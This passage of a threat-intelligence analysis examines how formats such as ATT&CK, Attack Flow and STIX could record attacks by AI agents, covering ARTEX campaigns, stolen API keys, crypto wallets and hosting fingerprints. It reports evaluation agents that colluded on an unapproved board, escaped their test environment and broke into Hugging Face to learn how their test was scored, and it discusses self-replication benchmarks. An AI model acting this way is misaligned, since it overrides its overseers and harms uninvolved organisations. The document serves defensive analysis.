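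MITRE's Attack Flow comes closer because it records how one action led to another. Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Language* defines it as an extension to STIX 2.1. An *action* is one use of a technique. A *condition* splits the flow according to what happened, and an *operator* joins branches with AND or OR. *Assets* are the machines, accounts or people involved. The five-minute theft might look like this, although Microsoft's account as reported gives only the first and last steps and the sign-in is an inference:

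```
Search code repositories for secrets   (T1593.003, ATT&CK v18)
  → condition: did a stolen secret work?
      no  → flow stops
      yes → Sign in to a cloud account      (T1078.004)
              → Read the cloud secrets store  (T1555.006)
```

Actions can have start and end times, so the flow can show that the whole sequence took five minutes. This timing is also useful for detection. An administrator may list accounts or connect to another machine on any working day, but it is much more suspicious if someone lists accounts, steals passwords, moves to another machine and collects files within minutes. An engineer at the security company Cribl makes this argument in TechRadar's *The most dangerous attacker of the past year looked completely ordinary*.

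Conditions also separate attempts from successes, which published reports can confuse. After breaking into ConnectWise's backup service, Storm-0940 used ARTEX against more than 2,250 customer cloud environments. According to Infosecurity Magazine's summary of the FBI alert, the break-in gave access to those environments, whereas NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* reports only attempted sign-ins. Microsoft's post also describes attempts and says most of the targeting failed, so the more limited account is probably right. The technique numbers would be the same whether or not the attempts succeeded.

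However, no standard Attack Flow field records who made a decision. A condition points to what happened next without showing whether a planner agent or a person chose it. Someone could add this with a small extension to each action, as in this invented example, which omits most of the required properties:

```json
{ "type": "attack-action", "id": "attack-action--3",
  "name": "Cloud Secrets Management Stores",
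  "technique_id": "T1555.006",
  "confidence": 70,
  "extensions": {
    "extension-definition--8": {
      "extension_type": "property-extension",
      "decided_by": "agent",
      "evidence": "controller-transcript" } } }
```

The `decided_by` field seems to belong on each step, because autonomy can vary within a single attack. A person may choose the target company while an agent chooses the route in. In Vapor Panda's transcripts, the operator's messages had the label "human instruction", so investigators could fill in the field for many of the steps. A victim with only network logs should leave it blank, because fast traffic may come from either an agent or a script.

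The format would be hard to use for every command. At 1,500 commands an hour, 11 days of continuous activity would produce 396,000 actions, so an analyst would have to group them. *Attack Flow* (Cunningham and Robbins, 2026) describes a new version that can draft a flow from a written report and suggest techniques the analyst may have missed. Its suggestions come from a model trained on threat reports and detection data. If most of that material concerns human attackers, the suggestions could make an agent's attack look more conventional than it was. The new version also accepts ATLAS techniques, so one flow could cover both a poisoned AI assistant and the ordinary break-in that followed.

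### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Someone who starts ARTEX wants an attack, but nobody appears to have wanted the one on Hugging Face, which took place between 11 and 13 July 2026 while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

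METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier*, the AI found previously unknown vulnerabilities, escaped its test environment and entered another company's working network.

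The table matches these facts to the closest ATT&CK entries. The matches are approximate, since the right sub-technique depends on technical details of each step.

| What happened | Closest entry in ATT&CK version 18 | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| The agents found unknown weaknesses and exploited them | Develop Capabilities: Exploits (T1587.004) | good |
| They got out of the test environment | Escape to Host (T1611), if the environment was a software container | good |
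| They entered Hugging Face's network | Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190), if they came in through an exposed service | good |
| They exchanged messages and files on a board | Web Service (T1102) | poor |
| About 700 of 1,200 agents joined in | none | |
| Nobody had told them to attack | none | |
| They were apparently trying to learn how their test was scored | none | |

The hacking steps have ATT&CK technique numbers, as CISA's claim would predict. Web Service (T1102) is a poor match for the message board because ATT&CK lists that technique under Command and Control, which covers an attacker's communication with compromised machines. The agents were exchanging messages with one another, and none of them was a victim's machine. An analyst who used T1102 would imply there was a controller to look for.

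A record based on the model or the harness also would not have shown whether a given instance took part in the attack, because about 500 agents in the same evaluation did not join it.

The absence of an instruction would make the intrusion a control incident under the definition from NIST, NSA and CISA. ATT&CK has no way to record this absence, because its entries describe an adversary's actions and presuppose that an adversary exists.

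The agents' motive is even harder to describe. METR judged that they broke in mainly to find out how the evaluation's scoring software worked, rather than to steal the answers. ATT&CK's tactics cover immediate goals, such as collecting data, but not the reason for wanting the data. STIX's suggested motives for threat actors include `accidental`, for well-meaning people who cause harm by mistake, and `unpredictable`, but neither describes a deliberate break-in to learn how a test is scored. METR's judgement is also an interpretation of what the agents wrote and did, and a model's written reasoning may not reveal what caused its behaviour, so any field for motive would need its own confidence value.

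Hugging Face could hardly have recorded the missing instruction or the motive, because the evidence was at OpenAI.

### Behaviours a self-sustaining agent would need

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI could switch them off. An agent without an operator would have to support itself. *RepliBench* (2025), a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute, divides that ability into four parts: obtaining resources, copying the model's weights from where they are stored, getting the copy running on other computers, and staying there for a long time.

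The institute tested five models. With ten attempts at each task, the best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. Models could rent cloud servers and copy weights past simple security, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would keep running. Those results are too old to show what current models can do. The four categories are still a useful list to check against the catalogues:

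| What the agent must do | ATT&CK version 18 | ATLAS | What neither records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain money, accounts and computing | Acquire Infrastructure (T1583), Establish Accounts (T1585), Financial Theft (T1657) | Acquire Infrastructure (AML.T0008), Establish Accounts (AML.T0021) | earning money legally and paying its own bills |
| Copy the weights out | Exfiltration Over Web Service (T1567) | Exfiltration via Cyber Means (AML.T0025) | that the thief is running on the weights it steals |
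| Run on other computers | Create Cloud Instance (T1578.002), Deploy Container (T1610) | LLM Prompt Self-Replication (AML.T0061), which copies only a prompt | one copy of an agent starting another |
| Keep running | Scheduled Task/Job (T1053), Create or Modify System Process (T1543) | AI Agent Context Poisoning (AML.T0080), which tampers with a victim's agent | that nobody is responsible for switching it off |

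Both catalogues cover most of what the agent would do if it broke into systems, but much less of what it would do if it behaved legally. Suppose an agent writes advertisements for small businesses, rents a server with the income and starts a second copy of itself there. T1583 covers adversaries who rent servers to prepare an attack, but this agent isn't attacking anyone. A hosting company might want to know about it, but there would be no ATT&CK technique to record.

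MITRE's rules of evidence would also keep an agent without an operator out of ATT&CK until someone confirmed a case. Self-replication could enter ATLAS sooner, because tests like those in RepliBench might qualify it as "feasible" or even "demonstrated". MITRE would first have to accept techniques in which the AI system is the adversary, which would be a considerable change to ATLAS.

The closest reported case is a campaign that Amazon observed between 3 October and 5 November, in which ARTEX agents stole keys to AI services and used them to pay for the search for more keys. According to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*, Amazon attributes the activity with moderate confidence to several groups with links to China, so people were probably in charge. In ATT&CK, the campaign would look like ordinary password theft. An analyst would have to trace the keys to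 discover that the thefts were keeping the agents running.

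## Recording wallets and API keys

Amazon could trace the stolen keys because the ARTEX agents had sent it their working notes. Some of the decoy servers in Amazon's MadPot network were posing as services that run AI models for other software. CJ Moses, Amazon's chief information security officer, reported in November 2026 that the agents' requests to the decoys included their memory of the campaigns they were running. Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026) explains that the agents treated the decoys as their own model service. They therefore sent their instructions, a history of the tools they had used and a log of what they had found.

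An agent incurs charges whenever it uses a model, and usually for the machine it runs on too. It can pay these charges or use access that someone else is paying for. The largest campaign in Amazon's records used other people's accounts. Its agents searched the internet for exposed *AI gateways* and similar applications. A gateway connects a company's software to its AI providers and stores a key for each one. Some of the exposed applications had no login, and others still had the default administrator password. The agents copied the keys, tested them and added the working ones to a shared pool. They used the pooled keys to access the models they ran on, and kept looking for more keys.

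They also graded their finds. Level 1 was a lead, level 2 was a working key, and level 3 was a measurable payoff, such as a balance they could spend.

Amazon's term "self-sustaining" describes how the operation paid for its models. People still directed the agents, according to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*, telling them which countries to work through and in what order, and putting mainland China off limits. Much of the evidence is the agents' own account of their work, which may contain mistakes, and Amazon cautioned that they had not necessarily broken into every target they named. It is unclear how much of the model bill the stolen keys covered.

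Attackers' interest in AI software grew quickly during the year. Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026) reports that attempts to exploit known flaws in this software rose from about 680,000 in the first quarter to 6.2 million in the third, as recorded by MadPot. The attempts were against decoys, so they reflect what attackers were looking for rather than how much they stole. Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026) describes a probable agent that got into a decoy and asked for a key to Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models.

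Getting money is harder in some respects. Another ARTEX campaign used deepfake video to try to pass identity checks at two cryptocurrency exchanges, and the identity-checking company's server rejected every attempt that Amazon recorded. But an agent can hold cryptocurrency without an exchange, because anyone can create a wallet on their own computer without showing identification.

### The fields of a wallet record

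A cryptocurrency *wallet* is software or a device that stores secret keys. Each key controls an *address*, a public string that other people can send money to. Payments are recorded on a *blockchain*, a shared ledger that, for most currencies, anyone can read.

Suppose an agent pays a hosting company 40 dollars for a server. It pays in USDC, a digital token that its issuer redeems for US dollars. A useful record of the payment would have seven fields:

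| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | Base | shows which ledger to look at |
| Address | `0x52ab...71d0` | identifies the account |
| Asset | USDC | one address can hold many currencies |
| Role | payer | separates the agent from the company it paid |
| Transaction | `0xe3c8...9f14` | lets a receiver check the payment |
| Time | 12 October 2026, 03:10 UTC | shows when the address was in use |
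| Basis for attribution | hosting company's billing record | shows why the sender blames an agent |

The chain needs its own field because an address that works on Ethereum also works on Base, Polygon and other chains that use the same format. The asset affects what anyone can do about the payment, since the issuer of USDC can freeze tokens at an address, but bitcoin has no issuer.

Leaving out the role could hurt bystanders. The hosting company's address may have received money from thousands of ordinary customers, and if a feed lists both addresses without distinguishing them, an exchange might refuse the hosting company's deposits.

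Anyone can check on the ledger that 40 USDC moved from one address to the other, but not that an agent sent it. Whoever reports that an agent sent the payment therefore has to give a reason for thinking so. Finding the wallet's secret key on the machine where the agent was running would be strong evidence. The billing record would be fairly good evidence, since it connects the payment to a particular server. A guess based on how other addresses behaved would be much weaker.

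ThreatConnect, which sells a platform for managing threat data, suggests that customers may also want an owner's location, a transaction history and a risk rating. A producer can leave out the history, because receivers will find a more recent version on the ledger. A rating is an opinion, so the record should name who made it.

Ethereum addresses may contain capital letters, which serve only to help software catch typing errors. One producer may write `0x52AB` and another `0x52ab` for the same account. Identifiers computed from the two spellings won't match unless the format requires one of them, as with the optional `/32` on an internet address.

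### What existing formats can hold

Core STIX has no objects for cryptocurrency, as dogesec found when it wanted to record ransom payments. The nearest substitute is the user-account object. It accepts new account types, so a producer could call a wallet a `cryptocurrency` account and enter the address as the user ID. Other organisations could store and search for the address, but their software would treat it like an email login, and nothing in the record would trigger a ledger lookup.

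dogesec wrote an extension with one object for wallets and another for transactions between them. The list of its objects on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, also has bank accounts and bank cards, which would help if an agent paid for its server with a stolen card. Turner, McCombie and Uhlmann, in *Ransomware-Bitcoin threat intelligence sharing using structured threat information expression*, proposed a similar pair of objects, but theirs describe addresses instead of wallets. If the bank used one scheme and the hospital the other, their software wouldn't recognise two records of the same payment. The names that Turner and colleagues chose also start with `x-`, the convention for an older kind of custom object that OASIS has deprecated in favour of extension definitions.

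MISP, the open-source sharing platform, is better equipped, with built-in fields for Bitcoin, Monero and Dash addresses and templates for other coin addresses and for Bitcoin transactions. It also includes INTERPOL's vocabulary for investigations of the dark web and virtual assets. The vocabulary has terms for different kinds of wallet, which help investigators consistently describe what they find, but it doesn't store wallet addresses.

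The US Treasury has included cryptocurrency addresses in its sanctions list since 2018. Each address is listed under a named person or organisation, so the attribution is a government decision, and American companies must block the owner's property. The list gives a currency code but not always a chain, so readers have to work out from the format whether an address marked USDT (a dollar-pegged token) is on Ethereum or Tron. It doesn't include transactions, and the Treasury warns that those listed may have other addresses.

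An agent without an operator would be hard to sanction because there would be no one to name. In 2024 a US appeals court ruled that the Treasury could not sanction part of the code behind Tornado Cash, a service that obscures where cryptocurrency came from, because nobody could own that code. Money in an agent's wallet can be spent by whoever holds the keys, but the Treasury would still have to identify an owner to sanction it.

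### One seed, any number of addresses

Most modern wallets generate their addresses from a single secret, the *seed*, which the owner can write down as 12 or 24 ordinary words. Twelve words encode 128 random bits. The software turns these into a master key, then feeds the master key and a counter into a hash function to get key 0, key 1, key 2 and so on. One parent key can produce about 2 billion (2^31) ordinary keys, and any of those can also be a parent. The same seed always gives the same keys, so an owner who loses the device can recover them from the words.

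A wallet address is therefore very easy to replace. An agent could use a new one for every payment without renting anything, and someone who saw two of the addresses couldn't tell that they came from one seed. On Bianco's pyramid, an address would sit near the file hash at the bottom.

Investigators who seize the machine may find the wallet's seed or an *extended public key*, either of which is much more useful than an address. They can use the seed to regenerate the whole wallet. An extended public key lets them list a whole branch of addresses but not spend from them. The seed should never go into a shared record, since any reader could take the money. Sharing the extended public key is less dangerous, but it would expose all past and future payments on that branch, a serious intrusion if the investigators had the wrong person.

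New addresses start out empty, however, so someone has to send money to each one. On most chains, that transfer stays visible permanently.

### Grouping addresses by shared spending

A Bitcoin payment can draw on several addresses at once. Suppose address A holds 0.03 bitcoin, address B holds 0.05, and a server costs 0.07. The wallet spends both, as follows:

```
Inputs                    Outputs
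A   0.03                  hosting company   0.07
B   0.05                  D (change)        0.0099
                          fee               0.0001
```

A payment that spends from addresses A and B needs a signature from each address's key, so the same party probably controls both. Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, pointed this out in 2008, and analysts now call it the *common-input heuristic*. If a later payment spends from both B and E, then A, B and E form one cluster, even if A and E never appear in the same transaction.

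D probably belongs to the same wallet, because it looks like change. But the ledger doesn't mark which output is the purchase and which is the change, so adding D to the cluster requires a further guess.

The heuristic fails in some well-known cases. In a *CoinJoin*, several people combine their payments into one transaction to obscure who paid whom. If 50 people take part, a naive program puts all 50 in one cluster, together with every address it had already linked to any of them. In a *PayJoin*, the recipient also contributes an input, so an agent that paid its hosting company this way would be put in the same cluster as the company. Exchanges cause a different problem because they pool their customers' deposits. A cluster may be correct but belong to an exchange, and an agent whose money passed through it was only a customer.

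It can also miss connections. If a wallet never spends from two addresses in the same transaction, the heuristic has nothing to go on.

On Ethereum and similar chains, an ordinary payment has only one sender, so the heuristic would not have helped with the 40 USDC. Analysts instead look for signs such as several addresses that got their first funds from one source or that pay into the same deposit account at an exchange. These signs can also mislead, because unrelated customers may use the same funding service.

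A shared record should therefore separate the addresses an investigator saw in use from those that clustering added, and list the transactions that linked them. A receiver who recognises one of those transactions as a CoinJoin can then undo the link. Even a correct cluster shows only that one party holds the keys, and that party could be a person, an agent or many copies of an agent sharing one wallet.

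### Why a stolen key can't go in a feed

Publishing a wallet address is safe enough, because knowing it doesn't let anyone spend the money. An API key is more like the wallet's secret key, because anyone who reads it can use it. Suppose the bank discovers that thieves have one of the hospital's API keys and includes the key in a warning to 1,000 subscribers. All of them could then run up bills on the hospital's account, and so could anyone who had broken into one of their networks.

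Thieves can find and try a leaked key within minutes. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) describes an experiment by Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University. They published 300 packages of ordinary web-server software, each containing decoy keys for Amazon's cloud service (AWS), OpenAI and Anthropic. They didn't advertise the packages. In the first round of 100, bots took a median of 51 seconds to try an AWS key and tried all 100 within 15 minutes.

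Attackers exploited the AI keys more slowly. Bots tested the OpenAI keys soon after publication and then left them alone for several weeks. About a month after the last batch, someone sent 143 requests with a single key in less than a day and emptied the account. The requests contained more than 18 million input tokens (fragments of text), an average of about 126,000 per request. This looks more like an agent resending a long working history than a person chatting, although someone could have been feeding in long documents.

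Tsouvalas and Nikiforakis speculate that thieves test the keys, then sell them to buyers who use them later. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes one market for stolen access, a site called silver.inc that resold unauthorised access to more than 30 AI providers at 40% to 60% below the normal price.

The security blog rud.is (2026) describes a bot that stole a decoy AWS key and, ten seconds later, tried to use it to call one of Amazon's cheapest models on Bedrock. It is nearly impossible to cancel a stolen key before anyone tests it, but cancelling it within a day may still prevent most of the loss.

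STIX has a field that could hold an API key. Version 2.1 added an optional `credential` string to the user-account object, according to *STIX2.0 to STIX2.1 changes*. The field came out of a 2017 discussion on an OASIS mailing list about default usernames and passwords that malware tries on its victims, so the specification limits it to cleartext credentials that analysts recover from malware and advises against using it to share personal information.

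That makes sense for a factory password like "admin", because attackers already have it and defenders need it to find devices that still accept it. It makes much less sense for the hospital's working key, since neither the field itself nor a data marking would protect it.

A 2017 proposal to OASIS would have created an object for collections of stolen logins, including a field for cleartext passwords, so that companies could help the affected users. The object isn't among the eighteen observable types in STIX 2.1.

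### Matching keys without revealing them

The hospital needs to find out whether one of its keys is on a list of stolen keys, and it can do that without the list's owner publishing the keys.

| Method | What the sender shares | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer's key identifier | the provider's own label for the key | someone who finds only the key may be unable to look up the label |
| Plain hash | a hash of the key | anyone can recover a key that is easy to guess |
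| Keyed hash | a hash that also depends on a group's secret | one member can expose the secret for everyone |
| Partial-hash lookup | a group of hashes that start the same way | someone has to run a server for queries |
| Private set intersection | scrambled values that two parties compare | the result isn't a record that others can subscribe to |

The simplest method is to use the issuer's label. An AWS key has two parts, an identifier and a secret, and the identifier also appears in the customer's activity logs. The bank could publish the identifier, and the hospital could search for it without anyone seeing the secret. The identifier isn't completely anonymous, because AWS runs a lookup service that gives the account number for any key identifier. OpenAI and Anthropic keys are single secret strings, with a separate label the customer can see in the account settings. A bank that found one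 of those keys on an infected computer would have to ask the issuer for the label.

A plain hash doesn't require the issuer's help. The bank publishes the key's SHA-256 hash, and the hospital hashes its own keys and compares. How well this protects the key depends on how many values it could have had. A computer that makes a billion guesses a second can hash all 2^32 IPv4 addresses in 4.3 seconds, which is why STIX's computed identifiers reveal the addresses behind them. A random 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, or about 3.4 × 10^38. At a trillion guesses a second, trying all of them would take

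```
3.4 × 10^38 ÷ 10^12 = 3.4 × 10^26 seconds ≈ 10^19 years
```

which is hundreds of millions of times the age of the universe.

But some keys aren't random. The security company Wiz tested 3,074 exposed installations of LiteLLM, a popular AI gateway, and 294 accepted the example administrator key `sk-1234`, according to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026). Hashing would not protect such a key, because guessing it takes one attempt. Producers should hash only keys that an issuer generated at random. They also have to agree on the exact text to hash, because a trailing space, or the word "Bearer" that often precedes a key in web traffic, would produce an unrelated hash.

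A thief with a pool of stolen keys could also hash each one, see which are on the list and use those first. The bank should therefore wait until the issuer has cancelled the hospital's key before publishing the hash. The hash is still useful after that, because if the hospital finds the matching key in a configuration file on one of its servers, it has a good idea of where the thieves got in.

Decoy keys should stay off such lists. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* reports an experiment in which security researcher HD Moore made nearly 2 million requests to AI services. He sent each decoy secret to only one provider, so if anyone used it later, he could tell where it had leaked. He found signs of compromise at at least three hosting providers. If he had published the decoys' hashes in advance, the thieves could have recognised and avoided them.

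A *keyed hash* would stop outsiders from guessing recorded values or checking keys they already have against the list. Fifty hospitals, for example, could agree on a secret and mix it into every hash. Any member could still test keys against the list, and if the secret leaked, every past record would be no more secure than a plain hash. The group couldn't easily recompute its old records with a new secret, because it would need the original API keys, which members should have deleted. Keyed hashes make more sense for guessable details, such as the email addresses an agent used to open accounts.

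Have I Been Pwned, a site that tells people whether their passwords have leaked, uses *partial-hash lookup*. The user's software hashes the password and sends only the first five characters of the hash. The site returns every hash on its list that starts with those characters, and the software checks locally for a full match. Five characters allow 16^5, or 1,048,576, different groups. If a list held 10 million stolen API keys, each group would have about ten entries, so the server would have a fairly good idea of what the hospital was asking about. Four characters would give 65,536 groups of about 153 entries, which hides the query better but requires a larger download. Standard TAXII doesn't support this kind of lookup because it has no filter for an object's contents.

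*Private set intersection* reveals even less. It lets two parties find the items they have in common without showing each other the rest. Suppose a provider has cancelled 100,000 keys and the hospital has 200 keys to check. One common version works like this:

1. The provider picks a secret number *a*, and the hospital picks a secret number *b*.
2. The hospital converts each of its keys *x* into a number *H(x)*, raises it to the power *b* and sends the results. The arithmetic is of a special kind in which nobody can feasibly work backwards to *b* or *x*.
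3. The provider raises each of these to the power *a* and returns them in the same order. It also sends *H(y)^a* for each of its own keys *y*.
4. The hospital raises the provider's numbers to the power *b* and looks for matches.

A key on both lists gives a match because the order of the powers makes no difference:

```
(H(x)^b)^a = (H(x)^a)^b
```

If both sides follow the steps, the hospital learns which of its keys the provider has cancelled, and the provider learns only how many keys the hospital checked. A dishonest participant could still enter guesses, and could discover the other side's entire list of IPv4 addresses by entering every possible one, but nobody can do this with random keys.

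All this adds fairly little for random keys. A record with the issuer's name, the issuer's label for the key if known, and a SHA-256 hash of the key would probably meet most of a hospital's needs.

### Getting the key cancelled

The full key should go only to the company that issued it, which can cancel it. GitHub, the code-sharing site, runs the best-known programme for doing this automatically:

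1. An AI provider gives GitHub a pattern that describes what its keys look like. A distinctive opening, such as `sk-ant-` for Anthropic, cuts down on false alarms.
2. GitHub searches public code for text that fits the pattern.
3. It sends each match to the provider in a signed message, along with the place where it found it.
4. The provider checks whether the key is real and then cancels it, restricts it or warns the customer.

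The message contains the key itself, which is harmless because the provider issued it. Cancelling a key immediately is safest for the account but may shut down the hospital's scheduling assistant during the working day. AWS usually restricts a leaked key and notifies the customer, who then has to replace it.

Scanning after publication has to be faster than bots, which needed less than a minute in the Stony Brook experiment. GitHub can also check code as a developer uploads it and block the upload before a recognisable key is published.

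Neither check would have found the keys in Amazon's case, because the agents took them from gateways, not public code. Microsoft (2026) described a similar theft in August, in which an attacker's program read the settings of a running LiteLLM gateway, picked out the provider keys and sent them to the attacker. With no public copy to scan, the issuers depend on whoever recovers the stolen pool to send them the keys. An administrator key like `sk-1234` has no outside issuer, so only the gateway's owner can change it.

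Restricting what a key can do may help more than fast reporting. In the second round at Stony Brook, some of the AI keys had restricted permissions, and nobody used those keys to run a model.

### A stolen key or an opened account

A provider that sees an agent misusing a key also has to work out whose key it is. If the agent stole it from the hospital, the provider should cancel the key, leave the account open and tell the hospital. If the agent or its operator opened the account, the provider should close the account and look for others like it. If a record confuses the two cases, the provider could ban a victim or leave an attacker's account running while it waits for the account holder to reply.

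VPNCentral's *Jailbroken Gemini helped a solo fraudster* summarises a Trend Micro investigation of a man who used 73 AI keys, most likely all stolen. A Gemini model helped him write a program that switched between them, which spread the cost across other people's accounts. MuleRun's *Respect to the Man Chasing AI Immortality* describes a system that opened its own accounts. MuleRun, a platform for running AI agents, found it operating across 885 accounts. Every 20 minutes, one part of the system registered new accounts and another looked for accounts with enough credit to run its workers. The system also revised its own code. These details come from MuleRun itself, and the system had a human creator, so it isn't an example of an agent without an operator. But its keys would all have come from accounts it had opened, so there would have been no theft victim to notify.

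Resale falls between the two, because an agent could buy access from a site like silver.inc without stealing anything, and the provider would still see a victim's key.

STIX can express the difference with relationships. In this simplified, invented example, an extension supplies the `api-key` type, and the hospital is the victim:

```json
{ "type": "api-key", "id": "api-key--1",
  "issuer": "models.example",
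  "issuer_key_id": "key_7Q2M",
  "sha256": "9c41...e07b" },

{ "type": "relationship", "id": "relationship--9",
  "relationship_type": "stolen-from",
  "source_ref": "api-key--1",
  "target_ref": "identity--hospital",
  "start_time": "2026-10-12T03:10:00Z",
  "stop_time": "2026-10-12T09:45:00Z",
  "confidence": 95,
  "description": "Found in an attacker's key pool; now cancelled." }
```

If an attacker opened the account, the relationship would be `registered-by` and point to the threat actor. The dates belong on the relationship because the key object is an observable, which a sender couldn't reliably update when the issuer cancelled the key.

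The provider usually has the best evidence for choosing between the two relationships. It can see when a customer created the account, how they paid and whether years of ordinary use came before the sudden change. But it may not be able to see what a thief did with a stolen cloud key. Krebs on Security (2024) reported that thieves were using stolen AWS logins to run AI models, and that none of the victims in one set of cases had turned on full logging of prompts and replies, which was off by default.

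A cloud key may give an agent access to computing power as well as models. Sysdig, a cloud security company, investigated an attacker who found AWS keys in a public storage folder, used them to run models on Bedrock, and then started machines with the specialised chips needed to train models. In such a case, the same stolen key would appear in a record of the agent's model access and in a record of where it was running.

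## Recording hosting patterns and agent software

A useful record of an agent's attack would combine what the target, the hosting company and the model provider know. Suppose an agent rents a server for 40 USDC and uses it to attack a hospital. The hospital sees only the requests that reach its own systems. The hosting company knows what machine the agent rented and which computers that machine contacts, although encryption hides most of the content. The model provider can read the agent's prompts but may know little about the server that sent them.

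| Trace | Who can usually see it | Closest STIX object | What has no field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network provider | anyone who has the address | autonomous system | nothing important |
| Rented machine | hosting company, account holder | infrastructure | type and number of chips |
| Server certificate | anyone who connects | X.509 certificate | which address presented it |
| Client fingerprint (JA4) | the site the agent contacts | network traffic | the fingerprint |
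| Server fingerprint (JARM) | anyone who probes the server | infrastructure | the fingerprint |
| Control panel | anyone, if it faces the internet | software | the server's reply headers |
| Tool-server connection | the tool server | network traffic | which tool the agent used |
| Timing of requests | the site the agent contacts | network traffic | speed and regularity |
| Calls to a model | hosting company, model provider | network traffic, domain name | the model and the amount of text |

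STIX's infrastructure object can connect these. A producer can link it to any observable with a `consists-of` relationship and to a tool such as ARTEX with a `hosts` relationship, and can date both relationships. The object has no fields for hardware, so "eight rented GPUs" (the chips that run most large AI models) would have to go in the description. An agent that uses a provider's model doesn't need its own GPUs, because its harness can run on an ordinary virtual machine (a rented share of a larger computer).

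The network provider is easy to look up but rarely informative, because a large cloud company has huge numbers of innocent customers. Knowing the provider is more useful when it is a *bulletproof* host, which ignores complaints about what its customers do. The Hacker News' *83% of Ivanti EPMM Exploits Linked to Single IP on Bulletproof Hosting* (2026) describes attacks on a flaw in Ivanti's device-management software, most of which came from one address at PROSPERO, a bulletproof host. The article passes on advice to block PROSPERO's entire autonomous system.

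### Fingerprints, tool servers and calls to models

TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS, starts with an unencrypted greeting in which the client lists the encryption methods and options it supports. Different programs send different lists. *JA4*, which the security company FoxIO published in 2023, condenses the greeting into a short code. A code that begins `t13d1516h2`, for instance, belongs to a client that used TLS 1.3, offered 15 encryption methods and 16 options, and preferred the HTTP/2 protocol. A scanner using *JARM* sends a server ten deliberately varied greetings and condenses the replies into a code. Servers with the same software and settings usually get the same code.

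Both codes identify software libraries better than they identify agents. ARTEX's developer wrote it in Go, a popular programming language, so its own connections may look much like those of any other Go program. The attack tools it runs have their own fingerprints. STIX has no standard field for either code, though a small extension to the network-traffic object could hold JA4.

Many agents reach their tools through the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), a common way of connecting AI models to other software. SANS Internet Storm Center, a threat-monitoring service, advises organisations to search their web logs for MCP requests such as `POST /mcp`. On a site with no MCP server, such a request means someone is looking for one. It doesn't prove that an agent was there, because a simple scanning script can send the same request. STIX can record the request with the standard HTTP extension to the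 network-traffic object.

An agent has to keep contacting its model if the model runs elsewhere. Spider's Web's *Program sam szuka otwartych drzwi w internecie* (2026) describes an ARTEX operation in October that processed about 36 billion tokens in roughly two weeks. At four bytes a token, that would be more than 100 gigabytes of text if the harness sent it uncompressed. A hosting company could notice that much traffic even though it couldn't read the contents.

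However, the stream's destination may be misleading. The Hacker News' *GoBruteforcer Botnet Targets Crypto Project Databases by Exploiting Weak Credentials* (2026) mentions attackers who scan for other people's misconfigured proxies to commercial models. If the agent uses one of these proxies, its hosting company sees traffic to an unfamiliar server, and the model provider sees the proxy's address instead of the agent's.

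Contact with other services can help narrow the search. Unit 42 investigated an attacker who ran DeepSeek in a harness called Hermes Agent and directed it over Telegram, a messaging service. The agent looked for targets with FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines. DeepSeek, Telegram and FOFA each have many legitimate users. A server that contacts all three within an hour is more unusual, although a security researcher's server might do the same.

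People with access to the machine itself can learn much more. *Blacklight* (Kramer, 2026) presents a toolkit that searches computers for files and other traces left by agent software. Attackers sometimes publish such files by accident. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online*, CrowdStrike uncovered the campaign against South Korean banks partly because the attackers left prompts, session histories and ARTEX configuration files in public folders. Standard file and directory objects can hold all of these, but the prompts and histories may include victims' data, which the sender should remove before sharing them.

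### Counting copies of ARTEX

In its November alert, the FBI said researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX consoles, the web pages from which operators direct the agents, on the public internet by early that month. According to The Vanguard USA, the cybersecurity news site The Record attributed the figure to Censys, a company that scans the internet. But Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* reports that Censys's own count, published on 5 November, was 1,465. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) reports that the security company Check Point found 1,608, and Shivam's *ARTEX explained* attributes the "more than 1,600" to Check Point. Check Point therefore seems the likelier source, unless the FBI had a later figure from Censys.

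The other two common figures measure the spread of the code. One is Infrawatch's count of variants, which Infosecurity Magazine dates to 24 November. The other is the number of *forks*, which are copies of the project in other users' GitHub accounts and take a click or two to make. Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026) reports that researchers at Datadog, a monitoring company, found that the project had passed 12,000 forks before its developer withdrew it.

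| Figure | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 2,557 (Check Point) | systems that host or once hosted a console | includes consoles that are no longer there |
| 1,608 (Check Point) | live consoles on the public internet | misses consoles behind firewalls |
| 1,465 (Censys) | machines with a public console | about 650 are in two blocks of identical set-ups |
| about 815 (Censys) | the machines outside those blocks | one operator may run several |
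| 130+ (Infrawatch) | variants of the software | depends on how different a variant must be |
| 12,000+ (Datadog) | forks on GitHub | includes copies nobody ran, misses direct downloads |

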